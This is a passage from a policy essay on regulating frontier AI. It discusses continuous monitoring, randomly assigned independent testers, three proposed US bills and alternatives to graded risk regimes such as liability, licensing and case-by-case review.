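The figures are arbitrary, and a regulator would need to adjust them. A developer could return to an approved version without a new assessment. For most events, a short automatic check could determine whether a full test is needed. China's data rules already limit reassessment in a similar way, to whatever a change affects.

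Monitoring would be continuous. Developers would record attacks, attempted misuse and misbehaviour by their own agents, and the authority's staff could read the unredacted records. This would cover only the services that developers run. For models with published weights, the authority would have to search for dangerous modified copies and learn what it could from incidents.

Instead of choosing and paying their own testers, developers would contribute to a fund and the authority would assign testers at random. A second team would repeat part of the work, as in the Gujarat pollution audits. The cost is manageable. With five frontier developers, 20 testers at each and $500,000 a year per tester, the fund would need $50 million a year, which is less than METR alone raised in half a year. Finding enough skilled testers would be harder. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and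 random assignment means little if only a handful of organisations can do the work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run tests could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch.

In a statement on the site Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy organisation Fathom, prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could attract better people than a government pay scale would. But in China, competition lowered the price of tests, and the public tenders gave no credit for accuracy. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes works when bad outcomes are common enough to count. If a verifier wrongly approved a model with a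 one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a disaster, the mistake probably wouldn't show up in their record before they retired.

### The American bills

Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 share parts of this design. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares the three.

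| Bill | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

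The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making testers independent of developers. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, covering the months when only a company's staff have a model. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but the Act's weakness is that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. That delay is more than twice as long as the time between the first model completing the UK institute's weakly defended network and the first completing its hardest network.

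The FRONTIER Act looks most like a graded scheme, but it grades companies rather than models. In its July version, requirements rose with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Size is easy to verify, but grading by size would put a large company's harmless model in the same tier as its most dangerous one.

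None of this is law yet, but the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay those auditors, the arrangement will share the basic weakness of China's testing market. Campaign groups including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked for more. Their September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards.

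Developers are lobbying too. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A company can sincerely want a lower compute threshold and still prefer a regulator with few powers over the models above it.

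### Governing without grades

Some critics would replace grades with liability. A developer would pay for the harm its models cause, and the government wouldn't have to predict which models are dangerous. The developer knows its models best, has a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers, and gains nothing by designing its models to fit a tier. The SAFE AI Act includes a version of this, making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

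Liability is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. For example, a developer with $50 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most $50 billion of that damage.

$$0.001 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$1\text{ billion} \qquad 0.001 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ million}$$

The public bears an expected loss of $1 billion a year, while the developer expects to pay a twentieth of that. Insurance could narrow the gap if the law required enough of it, but insurers would then want to sort models by danger, which is a form of grading. Liability has also met political resistance. After the fight over California's failed SB 1047, several state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

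The MONITOR Act's licensing approach replaces the graded scale with a single threshold, above which every model needs approval. This avoids arguments about whether a model belongs at the third level or the fourth, but its effectiveness then depends on where the threshold is set and whether the authority has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a requirement to test before release has force only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the federal testing centre. If the authority attached stricter conditions to some licences than to others, as it surely would, those differences would soon amount to a system of grades.

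Case-by-case review is the most serious alternative to a graded regime. China grades systems because it has far too many for officials to study individually, and they use the grades to decide which ones deserve attention. There are few frontier models. If five developers each released perhaps six important models a year, an authority could examine all 30 in detail without assigning them levels. Reviewers could also consider unusual combinations of abilities that a grading matrix did not cover.

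The drawback is that a developer could not know in advance what reviewers would demand, so it could not build the safeguards during training, even though some take months to build. Reviewers under pressure to approve a popular product would also have no written standard to point to. A short scale with published minimum controls would fix much of both problems, provided reviewers could always ask for more.

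The balance is different for applications, because thousands of hospitals, banks and schools will connect models to their systems and no authority can review them all. These organizations need a rule that an ordinary IT department can apply to its own systems, and the authority needs a way to decide whom to check. Graded protection was designed for this problem, so its methods will probably transfer better to a hospital's booking agent than to the model behind it.
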